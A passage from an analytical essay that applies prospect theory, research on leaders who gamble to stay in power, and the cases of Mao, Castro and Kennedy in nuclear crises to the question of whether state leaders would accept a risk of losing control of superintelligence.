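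Jimmy Carter acted from a position of loss when he tried to rescue the American hostages in Iran in April 1980, as did Dwight Eisenhower in his cover-up after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane in May 1960. Carter acted from a position of gain when he refused to admit the exiled Shah of Iran to the United States until October 1979, as did Eisenhower when he resisted the British and French attack on Egypt during the Suez crisis of 1956. Prospect theory predicts risk-taking in the first two decisions and caution in the other two.

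The rescue mission fits prospect theory well. In June 1979, before the crisis, a poll found that only 20% of Americans approved of Carter's foreign policy. Within weeks of the capture, more than sixty members of Congress backed a resolution preparing for military action if Iran did not release the hostages by a deadline. By April, negotiations had collapsed and 53 Americans were still captive. Carter, who had committed himself to peaceful solutions, then ordered a raid deep inside a hostile country. The raid freed no hostages, and eight American servicemen died.

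Carter was also running for reelection, so electoral self-interest may have favored the same choice. McDermott concedes that psychology adds little in such cases. The decisions about the Shah look like a better test, since Carter changed his answer as his own position changed. But the question had changed too, because by October 1979 the administration had learned that the Shah was ill. Four decisions, chosen partly because they seemed puzzling, can show that the theory makes sense of some real choices but not how often leaders behave this way.

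Taquechel's master's thesis, *Validation of Rational Deterrence Theory* (2010), applies expected-utility and prospect-theory calculations to Japan before Pearl Harbor and to the Soviet Union in the Cuban missile crisis. He starts from the puzzle that American deterrence failed against the much weaker Japan but succeeded against the stronger Soviet Union. Relative power alone cannot explain that difference, which is a reason to look at how each government saw its position. However, the thesis's model of deterrence is only notional.

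### The problem of finding the reference point

A leader's reference point is hard to identify, and scholars may be tempted to infer it from the behavior they want to explain. They would then conclude that a leader who gambled must have felt a loss and that one who held back must have felt secure. Used this way, the theory could fit any decision after the fact, so it would not help predict what a leader will do.

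McDermott recognizes the danger of circularity. Her main safeguard is to measure the president's position and the riskiness of the options separately, using different evidence for each. This works best in extreme cases such as Carter's in 1980, when nearly every indicator was bad. It is much less reliable when the indicators conflict, or when a leader cares about something that polls and economic figures do not capture. She replies that rational-choice theories have a similar weakness, because their users often infer people's values from their choices. That is a fair point against them, but it does not help predict what a leader will do next.

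McDermott reports that even in experiments, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had little success predicting which frames people would adopt. She suggests that the historical analogies a leader uses may offer a clue to the leader's frame. Another clue is that people adjust to gains faster than to losses, so a nation's former position can remain the reference point long after the nation has lost it. Kahneman and Tversky observed that people who have not yet come to terms with a loss tend to take bets they would normally refuse.

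The leader of a country in second place in the AI race could reasonably see its position as a gain compared with ten years earlier, or as a loss compared with the country in first place. Prospect theory can give opposite predictions for the two comparisons, and an outside analyst with perfect information about both countries' AI programs would still not know which comparison the leader was making.

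Advisers may have a good deal of influence here, because people, even experts, tend to accept whatever frame they are given. In a study of physicians that McDermott describes, 18% chose radiation over surgery for lung cancer when they saw survival rates, but 49% did when they saw the same figures as death rates. She recommends presenting the same options in several frames at once. An adviser could describe a superintelligence project both as a way to avoid falling behind and as a bet that stakes everything the country already has. Tests on politicians and members of the public give more direct evidence of how framing affects such choices.

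### Deterrence when the status quo is getting worse

A leader deciding whether to challenge a rival must also guess how the rival will respond. Carlson and Dacey (2006), in *Sequential Analysis of Deterrence Games with a Declining Status Quo*, add prospect theory to the traditional deterrence game. A Challenger faces a Defender whose preferences it does not know, while the status quo gets worse. Carlson and Dacey examine two common claims about how the Challenger will act, one for when it values the status quo positively and one for when it values it negatively. They find that both claims are false under some conditions. To predict the Challenger's choice, one also needs to know how the status quo compares with the other major payoffs in the game.

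A simple example illustrates why decline matters. Suppose a threat will lead either to a concession, worth +10 to the Challenger, or to a war, worth −10. If the Challenger maximizes expected value, it will accept up to a 45% chance of war when the status quo is worth +1, and up to 55% when it is worth −1. Under prospect theory, with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, the limits are about 16% and 34%. The Challenger is then more cautious in both situations, but the slight decline in the status quo more than doubles the risk it will accept.

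*The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes* (2008) reports that, in several formal models, very small changes in the value of the status quo can affect whether the Challenger makes a threat. No intelligence service can measure a foreign leader's satisfaction with the status quo that precisely. A government that relies on a rival's fear of losing control of AI may therefore find that this fear deters the rival for years, then stops deterring it after a setback that looked minor from outside.

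### Emotion at the nuclear brink

Prospect theory describes a regular pattern in people's choices, but a leader in a crisis may also be angry, humiliated or frightened. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott (2023) add these emotions to Thomas Schelling's older theory of nuclear crises. Schelling, an economist, asked how one nuclear power could threaten another when carrying out the threat would be suicidal. He compared the two sides to climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, but each can move closer to the edge, where either might slip and pull both over. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". The side that can bear more of this risk is likely to get its way.

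The political scientist Robert Powell saw a difficulty. If leaders are rational and remain in control, they will never choose mutual destruction, so little is left to chance apart from accidents. Pauly and McDermott reply that leaders can keep the choice and still be unpredictable, because neither side knows how the other will react under stress. They identify three sources of risk:

- **Accidents.** A leader may overreact to a chance event, such as a false warning of attack.
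- **Self-control.** Leaders differ in how well they can master their own responses to provocation or humiliation.
- **Control of others.** A subordinate may act without permission, and the rival's leader may mistake the act for a deliberate attack.

The Cuban missile crisis included examples of the first and third. An American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and another was shot down over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Neither event automatically started a war, because John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev still had to decide how to respond. Khrushchev proved less willing to let the risk grow.

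Pauly and McDermott put more weight on individual differences than McDermott did in her earlier book. Two leaders in equally bad positions may react differently because one controls his temper better. This makes the outcome of a crisis harder to predict from the situation alone, even if the analyst manages to identify the right reference point.

Their argument also suggests that fear of catastrophe could help the more reckless side, because the more one side fears disaster, the more leverage the other can get from the risk of it. If one government were visibly more afraid of losing control of AI, a bolder rival might press ahead in the hope of forcing concessions. But the comparison with a nuclear crisis is imperfect, since a government that gives up its own AI project is still exposed to the risk from its rival's.

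The timing of the choice also differs. A leader can still decide not to launch after a nuclear accident, but may have no decision left to make once people have lost control of a superintelligence. A leader's temperament would therefore matter most before that point, for example when engineers report a dangerous fault in a system on the same day that spies report a rival's breakthrough.

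## Leaders who gamble to stay in power

Prospect theory explains risk-taking by how a leader sees the country's position. Political scientists can explain gambling for resurrection, a leader's last attempt to keep office or stay alive, without assuming any special psychology. If the gamble fails, the country suffers most of the harm, while the leader would have lost office or life anyway.

### Why judging leaders by results invites gambles

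Voters, generals and party colleagues usually know less about foreign affairs than the leader they keep in office. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, ask how such people can discourage a leader from being too aggressive or too passive. Supporters often cannot tell whether a decision to fight was sensible at the time, so they have to judge it by how the conflict turned out, and some able leaders lose office through bad luck. The threat of removal deters reckless wars, but a leader who is losing a war may fight on when well-informed supporters would want to stop, because ending it then would mean losing office.

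Other scholars apply the same logic to starting a conflict. In *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), Chiozza and Goemans summarize the argument that a leader who expects to lose power soon has little time in office left to lose, so even a small chance of a victory that would prolong it can make war attractive. The leader's punishment is "truncated", meaning that defeat cannot make it much worse.

A simple example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a policy's results follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and a leader needs a result of at least +1 to stay in power. The spread in the table is the standard deviation.

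| Policy | Average result | Spread | Chance of +1 or better | Chance of −3 or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0.5 | 2.3% | about one in a billion |
| Risky | 0 | 2 | 31% | 7% |
| Risky and worse on average | −1 | 2 | 16% | 16% |

The cautious policy gives the leader almost no chance of staying in power. The third policy is worse for the country but makes the leader about seven times as likely to survive. It would still give the leader better odds than the cautious policy unless its average result fell to −3 or lower. A secure leader, who can survive a result as low as −1, does better with caution. The cautious policy keeps that leader in power 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the risky policy with the same average.

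The incentive also depends on whether a leader would be punished more for a large defeat than for a small one. In *War and Punishment* (2000), a study of why the First World War lasted so long, Goemans argues that this varies with the type of regime. Democratic leaders prefer to withdraw quickly from a war they are not winning, to appease the public, and autocrats do so to avoid being overthrown by enemies at home. Leaders of mixed, or semi-repressive, regimes, which shut much of the population out of power but contain several competing groups, are more likely to gamble. They expect severe punishment after even a modest defeat, and a disastrous one would add little to it, so they see little extra personal risk in fighting on in the hope that the war will turn.

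### How institutions shape a leader's attitude to risk

Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that a leader can behave like a lover of risk without being one. Let x be the outcome of a dispute, from 0 for total defeat to 1 for total victory. Each of n supporters backs the leader with a probability s(x), which rises with x, and the leader needs a majority. The leader's chance of keeping office is then roughly:

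Φ[√n × (s(x) − 1/2)]

Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. The formula makes an S-shaped curve when plotted against x. The curve is steep in the middle, where a slightly better outcome can turn a minority into a majority, and flat at both ends.

Suppose that there are 200 supporters and that s(x) equals x. A leader who is certain of an outcome of 0.4 has about an 8% chance of keeping office. An even bet between 0.2 and 0.6 has the same average but raises that chance to about 46%. The best gamble available with that average is bolder still. It gives a 65% chance of an outcome just above 0.6 and a 35% chance of total defeat, and the leader survives about 62% of the time. A leader who is certain of 0.6 already has a 92% chance and would be foolish to gamble. (An exact calculation makes the curve steeper, but the shape is the same.)

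The leader in this model cares only about keeping office. Because the only possible results are keeping it or losing it, a timid leader and a bold one would take the same gamble. Prospect theory predicts a similar pattern but attributes it to how the leader perceives the options. If the cause is instead what supporters will do after a defeat, describing the options differently will not change the leader's mind.

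Goemans and Fey then model bargaining between two such leaders. The leader who is ahead can make an offer, and the one who is behind can accept it or gamble. They settle if the outcome matters more to the supporters of the leader who is ahead. If it matters more to the rival's supporters, the leader who is ahead prefers to let the rival gamble, because the concessions needed to prevent the gamble would be too damaging at home. Both leaders know this in advance, so better information would not prevent it.

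### Germany's submarine decision of 1917

Goemans and Fey trace this logic in Germany's decision of 9 January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which exposed neutral as well as enemy ships to attack. By then Germany's civilian and military leaders agreed that they would probably lose the war if it continued as it was. They also believed that a peace without gains would bring down the monarchy. They refused to give the working class more political power, so they planned to reward its sacrifices with conquered land and with payments from the enemy that would make higher taxes unnecessary. Britain's leaders instead extended the vote as a reward, more than doubling the electorate in 1918.

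The submarines might force Britain to negotiate before American help could arrive, but they would probably also bring the United States into the war. After a meeting on 8 January, Field Marshal Hindenburg noted that the high command expected war with America. The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, who had long opposed the campaign as an all-or-nothing gamble, asked what would happen if the admirals were mistaken. The Admiralty asked in reply where Germany would be by autumn if it had not used the submarines. The campaign began on 1 February, and on 2 April President Wilson asked Congress to declare war. Germany lost the war the following year, and a revolution ended the monarchy.

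Two other explanations fit less well. One is that Germany wanted to signal its resolve, but it had already begun such campaigns in 1915 and 1916 and backed down both times, so Britain would have learned little from a third. The other is that Germany's leaders distrusted any peace treaty and wanted a stronger position for the next war. But they were willing to restore Belgium on certain conditions, even though restoring it would have made Germany harder to defend, and most of their new demands were economic.

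The leaders' interests are harder to separate from the country's. If Germany was going to lose anyway and Britain was offering only harsh terms, a patriot with no fear of revolution might have made the same choice. But the interior secretary, Karl Helfferich, had warned in August 1916 that the campaign could only lead to catastrophe. Goemans and Fey chose this case for its importance and acknowledge that it cannot replace a test on many cases.

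### Insecure leaders start fewer conflicts

The larger tests concern diversionary war, the theory that leaders in trouble at home start conflicts abroad. They might do so to rally the public, to blame a foreigner for their failures, or to gamble that a victory will keep them in power. Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *Avoiding Diversionary Targets*, criticize most earlier tests for comparing countries when the theory is about leaders. They add that almost none accounted for the way a conflict can itself endanger a leader's hold on power.

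Their 2003 study corrects both faults. It covers 1,505 leaders of 162 countries from 1919 to 1992, with a separate record for each leader in each year. The United States has two entries for 1953, for example, because Eisenhower, not Truman, decided to start a crisis with Guatemala that year. Chiozza and Goemans first estimate each leader's risk of losing office and likelihood of starting an international crisis, then use each estimate to help explain the other.

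One study found that leaders at low risk of losing office are about three times as likely to start a crisis as those at high risk, the opposite of what diversionary theory predicts. An autocrat's chance of starting a crisis in a given year is about 2.4% when the risk of losing office is low and 0.8% when it is high. For democratic leaders, the figures are 2.8% and 0.9%. Secure leaders may start more crises because they can survive a defeat.

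Insecure leaders hold back even though victory would help them. An autocrat at peace has about a 6.8% chance of losing office in a year, compared with 2.9% after a victory and 5.8% after a defeat. For democratic leaders the figures are 16.8%, 8.6% and 14.9%. On these figures, leaders who lose a conflict are no more likely to lose office than leaders at peace, so the gamble looks better than the theory requires. Leaders may still refuse it because supporters punish a leader for putting the country in danger. At peace, an autocrat who seems very likely to start a crisis has a 13% chance of losing office, compared with 2% for one who seems unlikely to. Foreign governments may also avoid giving a desperate leader an opportunity to start a conflict.

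### What happens to leaders after they fall

The 2003 study counts losing an election and losing a civil war equally as a loss of office. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) separates the two, using data on 2,130 leaders from 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. A removal is regular if it follows the country's rules, as when a leader retires or loses an election, and irregular if it breaks them, usually by force. In the year after leaving office, 92% of leaders removed regularly suffered no punishment. Only 20% of those removed irregularly escaped punishment, while 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison and 18% were killed.

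A conflict has little effect on a leader's risk of regular removal but a large effect on the risk of irregular removal. The next table gives the estimated chance of irregular removal within five years for leaders of mixed regimes who took power irregularly.

| What the leader does in the first year | Chance of irregular removal |
|---|---|
| Stays at peace | 33% |
| Starts a crisis and wins | 19% |
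| Starts a crisis that ends in a draw | 21% |
| Starts a crisis and loses | 37% |
| Starts a war and loses | 62% |

A crisis short of war is a good bet for such a leader, since victory lowers the risk by 14 percentage points and defeat raises it by only about 4. If a draw is not possible, the leader gains from starting a crisis when the chance of winning is above 22%. War is much less attractive, because the leader would need about a 67% chance of winning even if victory helped as much as it does in a crisis. The estimated benefits of victory are uncertain, especially in war, where Goemans finds no statistically significant effect on irregular removal.

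These figures are evidence against the idea that defeat cannot make a leader worse off, and Goemans says they refute this part of Downs and Rocke's theory. But they apply to a leader who would probably survive by staying at peace. A leader who is almost certain to face a coup has much less to lose, and Goemans still concludes that gambling for survival may be worthwhile for leaders who fear irregular removal.

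Some of the benefit comes from starting the conflict, whatever its result, perhaps because an army at the front cannot easily seize the capital. Goemans's main example is Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, who sent troops into Tanzania in 1978 to pursue mutineers from his own army. A leader like Amin may use a war to break up a plot, without much hope of winning.

Chiozza and Goemans develop the distinction in their book *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011). According to the summary on the University of Rochester's *Leaders and Conflict* page, leaders who expect no punishment after leaving office avoid conflict because they have much to lose from it and little to gain. Leaders who expect punishment have the opposite incentives and may seek conflict.

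This largely reconciles the theory with the 2003 results. Many leaders at high risk of losing office are democrats who will retire safely, and a war could turn an ordinary electoral defeat into something worse. When researchers group them with dictators who fear execution, the democrats' caution can hide the dictators' recklessness. The 2003 figures for autocrats do not rule this out, because the study estimates a single effect of insecurity for all types of regime and does not test whether autocrats who fear a coup behave differently from other insecure leaders.

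The tests also count only crises that leaders start, while Downs and Rocke's theory concerns leaders who refuse to end a conflict that is already going badly, as Germany's leaders did in 1917. Insecure leaders may rarely start conflicts but also rarely end them once involved.

### Conditions for a gamble on AI

All of this evidence concerns wars and crises. A leader would gamble on superintelligence in the same way only if falling behind in AI meant personal ruin. Defeat in war is public, which helps a leader's enemies act together, but supporters may hardly notice that their country has fallen behind in AI until it loses a war or its economy suffers. A leader who is already in danger for some other reason, and who sees superintelligence as a way to survive, is more likely to gamble on it.

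Few leaders of the countries able to build superintelligence are likely to be in that position. Under the classification in *War and Punishment*, the United States is a democracy and China is closer to a full autocracy than to a mixed regime, the type most prone to gamble. In Goemans's later data, an autocrat has about a 3% chance of irregular removal in the first year and 14% within five years. These are averages over many countries, so a particular leader may have good reason to feel less safe.

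The leader must also have a project that can still succeed in time. The lagging state in the race models has some chance of overtaking, but a country without advanced chips or skilled engineers has none. Timing may rule out many other leaders. One who expects a coup in the spring gains nothing from a system that will be ready in three years, whereas Germany's admirals promised results within months. An AI project also can't send disloyal officers to the front, as a war can, though an early version of the system might help to find them.

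If the project could succeed in time, the leader's tolerance for danger could be enormous. Let h be the leader's chance of keeping office by holding back, g the chance that the project succeeds and saves the leader, and c the chance that it ends in loss of control. Otherwise, the project changes nothing. A leader who cares only about office goes ahead if:

c < g × (1 − h)/h

Suppose the project has only a 5% chance of success. A secure leader, with h at 90%, accepts up to about a 0.6% risk of losing control, while a leader with h at 10% accepts up to a 45% risk.

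That calculation treats the leader's own fall and everyone's ruin as equally bad. Truncated punishment is a reasonable assumption for an ordinary war, where a defeated leader can suffer nothing worse than death, but an uncontrolled AI might also kill the leader's children and destroy the nation whose gratitude the leader hoped to win. Suppose the leader sees the step from removal to loss of control as being as bad as the step from staying in office to removal. The limit then falls from 45% to about 4%. Fear of losing control can thus still restrain a desperate leader who cares whether other people survive, but it has the least effect on one who does not.

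Finally, the people around the leader must be unable or unwilling to stop the project. Germany's generals supported the submarine campaign because they expected to lose their own privileges in a revolution. The colleagues of a leader who gambles on AI might instead be able to keep their posts under a successor, in which case they would do better to remove the leader than to risk their lives for the leader's career. But they would have to know how dangerous the project was, and the gap in knowledge that Downs and Rocke describe could be very wide in this case. A general can see that a front is collapsing but may have to take the leader's word that an AI system is under control.

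A leader who would never knowingly start a risky AI project might still refuse to stop one that turned out to be risky. A leader who has promised the country supremacy and then learns that the system has a dangerous fault is in much the same position as one who is losing a war. Pausing would be a visible failure, while continuing might still bring success before anyone else learned of the fault.

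## Nuclear-age leaders who said they would accept mass destruction

A nuclear war could have killed a large part of mankind, so it resembles what people fear from an uncontrolled AI much more than an ordinary war does. Some leaders said they would accept even a nuclear war. Mao Zedong told foreign communists that the death of half of mankind would not be so bad, and Fidel Castro advised the Soviet Union to destroy the United States if Americans invaded Cuba. If they meant it, a leader can clearly foresee a catastrophe and still go ahead. But it is easy to talk about accepting mass death when nobody has to act on it, so the setting and the speaker's conduct matter as much as the words in judging whether a leader meant them.

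### Mao and the surviving half

Mao spoke in Moscow on 18 November 1957 to delegates from more than sixty communist and workers' parties. The Soviet Union had just launched its first two satellites, and he argued that the communist "East Wind" now prevailed over the West. He said his camp needed fifteen years of peace, after which nobody would dare to fight it. The worst case was that the "imperialists" would start a nuclear war before then. According to *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (1957), he guessed that such a war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, thought that figure was probably too low, and said it would "not be that bad" even if half died. He expected the other half to survive in a wholly socialist world and the population to recover within fifty or a hundred years.

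Mao also edited the speech himself. In his version, *Speech at a Meeting of the Representatives* (1957), he keeps the numbers but softens the tone. He says half of mankind would die only "if the worst came to the worst", and adds that the Chinese desire peace because they have not finished building their country. Since his own text repeats the central claim, an interpreter can't have invented it.

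In both versions, Mao was describing how to face a war that the enemy had imposed, and did not say he would choose war over peace. He also denied that everyone would die. In the edited text, a foreign statesman believes that nuclear war would annihilate mankind, and Mao replies that half would live. He therefore resembles the leader who thinks the danger is small at least as much as the one who would risk everything for supremacy. His words are weak evidence of how he would have treated a danger that might leave no survivors.

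The unedited text identifies the statesman as Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister of India, who had visited Beijing in October 1954. The Wilson Center Digital Archive holds Chinese and Indian records of a long conversation between Mao and Nehru on 23 October, *Minutes of Chairman Mao Zedong's Second Meeting with Nehru* (1954) and *Minutes of Talks with Mao Tse-tung, Beijing, 23 October 1954* (1954). Neither contains the remark about half of mankind. Mao may have made it at another meeting, or made the story more striking for his Moscow audience.

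Mao's actual remarks to Nehru that evening were milder. In the Chinese record, he expects hundreds of millions of casualties in a third world war and says that atomic bombs differ from swords and rifles only in how many people they kill. Nehru answers that such a war could destroy both sides' governments and industry within weeks and leave nobody able to make peace. He adds that Mao's argument almost makes war welcome, since Mao credits the two world wars with bringing revolution and independence to much of the world. But Mao concludes that another world war should not be fought. He suggests a nonaggression treaty for all nations and says a war would halt the Five-Year Plan, into which China had put all its funds.

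Nehru then imagined a death ray that would let a small group cause huge destruction. In the Chinese record, Mao replies that whoever had such a weapon would be afraid of it, and afraid that others had it too. This is the closest he comes to describing self-deterrence. The Indian note-taker recorded only that people fear weapons and also fear revolutions.

### China's conduct in two crises

Less than a year after the Moscow speech, Mao risked a war with the United States. In August 1958 Chinese guns began shelling Jinmen, an island that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists held just off the mainland. American warships escorted supplies to the island, and Mao ordered his gunners not to fire on them. In October he suspended the shelling, then resumed it on alternate days. He never tried to land troops on Jinmen.

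In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Later that year Soviet officials hinted at an attack on China's nuclear sites, and China then agreed to talks. In October many Chinese leaders left Beijing because they feared a surprise strike.

In both crises Chinese forces fired first on a nuclear power or its ally, but Mao kept each fight small and backed away when it threatened to grow. China's nuclear weapons program showed similar restraint. China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first. Such a promise is easy to make, but during Mao's lifetime China built at most a few hundred warheads, too few to be of much use for starting a nuclear war, while the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands.

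### Belief, bluff and ideology

The simplest reading of the Moscow speech is that Mao believed it, and he probably thought that China would survive. He said that the Politburo, the party's top leadership, had discussed the question several times, and in 1954 he had told Nehru that bombing could not destroy China completely.

Another possibility is that Mao was bluffing because China was weak. He said in Moscow that China had only hand grenades, and it depended on Soviet bombs. A country in that position invites nuclear threats if its leader seems frightened, so he had a motive to seem calm. He also had reason to expect that his views would reach other governments. He told Nehru that India was better placed than China to advise President Eisenhower against war, and Nehru offered to work through Britain and Canada.

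The speech was also an ideological performance. Mao complained that too many communists were in awe of American steel and aircraft, and he repeated his saying that all reactionaries are "paper tigers". He said that communists should despise the enemy as a whole but take him seriously in every particular fight, and that neglecting the second part would be adventurism. His own behavior in 1958 broadly followed this advice.

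Finally, his rivals had a motive to exaggerate. When China and the Soviet Union fell out, Moscow accused the Chinese of warmongering, and a recklessly worded quotation suited its case. TIME reported Beijing's reply that small wars need not turn into nuclear ones, which is quite different from saying that nuclear war would be tolerable.

These readings can all be partly true. Mao probably did believe that China would survive a nuclear war, and his indifference to the dead was probably partly for show. That would explain why he took such care to avoid a nuclear war while speaking of it so lightly. Few people abroad distinguished what he believed from what he said for show, and such remarks added to American alarm about a Chinese bomb.

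### Castro's letter of 26 October 1962

Castro wrote during a crisis in which he expected an attack at any moment. The Soviet Union had secretly placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the United States had discovered them and blockaded the island. At about two in the morning on 27 October, Castro went to see the Soviet ambassador, Aleksandr Alekseev, and stayed until seven. Alekseev's *Ciphered Telegram from Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to the Central Committee* (1962) describes Castro dictating a letter to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, over and over. Castro put the chance that the Americans would not attack at 5%.

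In his letter dated 26 October, which the Kennedy Library reproduces as *Fidel Castro's Letter*, Castro expects an attack within 24 to 72 hours. He thinks an air strike is more likely than an invasion, and does not ask for a nuclear response to an air strike. But if the Americans invaded to occupy the island, he writes, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons, and that would be the moment "to eliminate this danger forever", however "harsh and terrible" the solution. Alekseev found the phrasing so complicated that he asked whether Castro meant a nuclear first strike. Castro said he did not want to put it so directly, but that they should act first and erase the enemy from the face of the earth if the enemy attacked Cuba.

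Castro's reasoning resembles Tan's model of the AI race. He assumed that an invasion would lead to nuclear war whatever Moscow did, so the only choice left was who struck first. He expected Cuba to be destroyed either way. *Dark Beyond Darkness* (Blight and Lang, 2018) describes Cuban leaders who believed the island was doomed and wanted its destruction to serve a purpose, by taking the United States with it. This is not quite gambling for resurrection, since Castro did not expect the strike to save him.

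Khrushchev, who could still see a way out, announced on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade. Two days later, in a letter collected in *Cuban Missile Crisis* (2015), he told Castro that his proposal for a first strike was wrong. He wrote that it would have started a world war in which Cuba burned first, and that communists fought imperialism "not in order to die". He had been blunter in private before he dictated that reply. In *Notes of N.S. Khrushchev* (1962), he says that Castro suggested nuclear war out of desperation, and compares him to a peasant who is saved from a mauling when a farmhand kills the bear, then complains about the damage to its skin.

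### Disputes over what Castro meant

Castro protested as soon as he read Khrushchev's reply. According to *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962), Castro said that Khrushchev had misunderstood him or received a bad translation, and that he himself had proposed a strike only if the enemy attacked Cuba and Soviet soldiers were dying beside Cubans. Alekseev answered that Moscow had understood the condition. He later gave Castro the Russian text to compare with his drafts, and reported that the translation was accurate.

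However, Alekseev was judging his own embassy's work, and in the same telegram he admits changing a phrase in a letter from Khrushchev before passing it on to Castro. The Russian text, available in English as Castro's *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962), is a little more tentative. In it, Castro describes an invasion as the right time for "considering the elimination" of the danger. But what he told Alekseev that night leaves little doubt about his meaning.

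The letter was secret until 1990. Khrushchev's son Sergei had told Americans at a 1989 conference that Castro wanted a preemptive strike, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fidel Castro was pushing for nuclear annihilation of the US*. After the letter's release, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline *Castro Urged Soviet Nuclear Attack in '62*, while the Deseret News chose *Letter Shows Castro Opposed Pre-emptive Strike Against U.S* (1990). Each headline is partly right, since Castro opposed an immediate strike but favored one after an invasion. Some later accounts also leave out this condition. The Center for Free Cuba's *OTD Castro sends letter to Khrushchev requesting nuclear first strike on USA* (2022) relies on a version by Fyodor Burlatsky, a former aide to Khrushchev, that does not match the archival text.

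Castro did not later disown the advice. At a conference in Havana in 1992, Robert McNamara, who had been Kennedy's defense secretary, asked him about the warheads, according to the History News Network. McNamara recalled in the documentary *The Fog of War* that Castro said he had known about them, that he had recommended their use, and that using them would have led to Cuba's total destruction.

In 2010 the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg asked Castro whether his recommendation still seemed logical. Castro answered that "knowing what I know now, it wasn't worth it", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fidel Castro redux. Why he's talking so much now*. The Cuba scholar Julia Sweig, who was there, thought he was reinventing himself as a senior statesman, the Foreign Policy Association reports, so his regret may have been partly for effect. Still, he didn't deny making the recommendation,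 though someone trying to improve his reputation would have had good reason to.

### Who controlled the warheads

McNamara also learned in Havana that there had been about 162 nuclear warheads on the island. Roughly 90 were tactical weapons that could have been used against an American landing, he says in the Carnegie Endowment's *Four Miscalculations Almost Equaled One Nuclear War* (2001). Accounts differ on how ready they were. Blight and Lang write that Soviet technicians had prepared them for firing, but a letter in The New York Review of Books quotes the Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov as saying that nobody had yet released the warheads for use and that they were 250 to 300 kilometers from their intended sites. None were under Cuban command. In a message published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Khrushchev assured Kennedy that the weapons were "in the hands of Soviet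 officers".

Castro could therefore urge a nuclear strike but not order one. He did command fifty anti-aircraft batteries, and he ordered their crews to shoot at American planes, knowing that this might bring on the attack he expected. When Khrushchev asked him on 28 October not to give the Americans a pretext, Castro agreed to hold fire while negotiations lasted.

The boldest words came afterwards from Ernesto "Che" Guevara, Cuba's minister of industries, who told London's *Daily Worker* that if the missiles had remained, Cuba would have defended itself by using them all against "the very heart of the U.S.", including New York. TIME's *Cuba* (1962) reports that the paper's communist editors cut his more warlike remarks. Realtime1960s' *Guevara Cuba Planned Nuke Attacks on Key U.S. Cities in October*, a repost of the original agency story, dates the interview to two weeks after the Soviets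 had crated the missiles. Guevara was threatening to use weapons that had never been his and were no longer available. Alekseev heard that Guevara had not spoken when the Cuban leadership met to discuss their removal.

### Four tests for such statements

These cases suggest four questions to ask when a leader says he would accept catastrophe. Did he say it in private, with no crowd to impress? Was a decision pending, so that someone might act on his words? Did he risk anything by saying it? And did he prepare to do what he said?

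| Test | Mao in Moscow, 1957 | Castro to Khrushchev, 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Private | No, he addressed more than sixty parties | Yes, and the letter was secret for 28 years |
| Decision pending | No | Yes, within 72 hours by his own estimate |
| Costly to the speaker | Slightly | Yes, he risked Cuba's existence and Moscow's trust |
| Matched by preparations | No, he planned for fifteen years of peace | Partly, he ordered his gunners to fire but had no nuclear weapons |

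Castro does much better than Mao on all four. Mao was discussing a hypothetical war in front of people whose courage he wanted to raise, while Castro thought he had three days to live and was writing to the one man who could act on his advice. Mao was milder with Nehru, when fewer people were listening, than with the delegates. Castro was harsher in private with Alekseev than in the letter, which he had worded carefully to avoid sounding too direct. This suggests that Castro wasn't bluffing, since a bluffer has no reason to be more extreme in private.

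The letter did hurt Castro, because an ally who sounds ready to die is dangerous to involve in a compromise. The historian Vladislav Zubok, introducing the documents in *Mikoyan's Talks*, connects the letter with Moscow's decision to leave Cuba out of the negotiations.

Passing the tests shows that Castro meant what he said that night, but not that he had a lasting desire for catastrophe. Within two days he was holding his fire, and by 2 November Alekseev thought he was coming around. It also does not show that he would have given the order himself, since recommending a terrible act is easier than carrying it out. His case supports the claim that a leader may see the danger clearly and still press for the act that would cause it. It does not show that such a leader will control the means to act, because here the person who controlled them refused.

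### Kennedy's odds

John F. Kennedy made no such statements, but in 1962 he too took a risk he thought was enormous. His aide Theodore Sorensen later wrote that Kennedy had put the odds that the Soviets would go all the way to war at between one in three and even. The lower figure is more than 100,000 times Compton's limit of three in a million for the risk of igniting the atmosphere, though a nuclear war in 1962 would not have killed everyone, as igniting the atmosphere would have.

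There is reason for some caution about the number. Kennedy gave it after the crisis had ended well, when a high estimate made the success look greater, and a loyal aide passed it on. It also covers the total danger, some of which he would have faced whatever he did about the missiles. He rejected the air strike that many of his advisers wanted, chose a blockade, and offered to promise not to invade Cuba, which let Khrushchev withdraw the missiles.

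Even so, if the odds are close to what Kennedy believed at the time, he went ahead with the blockade while seeing a large chance of war. An analyst who judged danger only by what leaders said about mass death would have worried about Mao in 1957, when China had no nuclear weapons, but not about Kennedy, who commanded thousands of them.

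## The claim that rogue-state leaders cannot be deterred

Mao's remarks about nuclear war most worried American officials in the years just before China had a bomb, when they had to judge whether the threat of retaliation that seemed to restrain the Soviet Union would restrain him too. Their successors faced the same question about Saddam Hussein, the Kim family in North Korea and the clerics who rule Iran, and some decided that no threat would reliably deter such leaders. If those officials were right, fear of losing control of AI would probably not deter such leaders either.

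### American plans to stop the Chinese bomb

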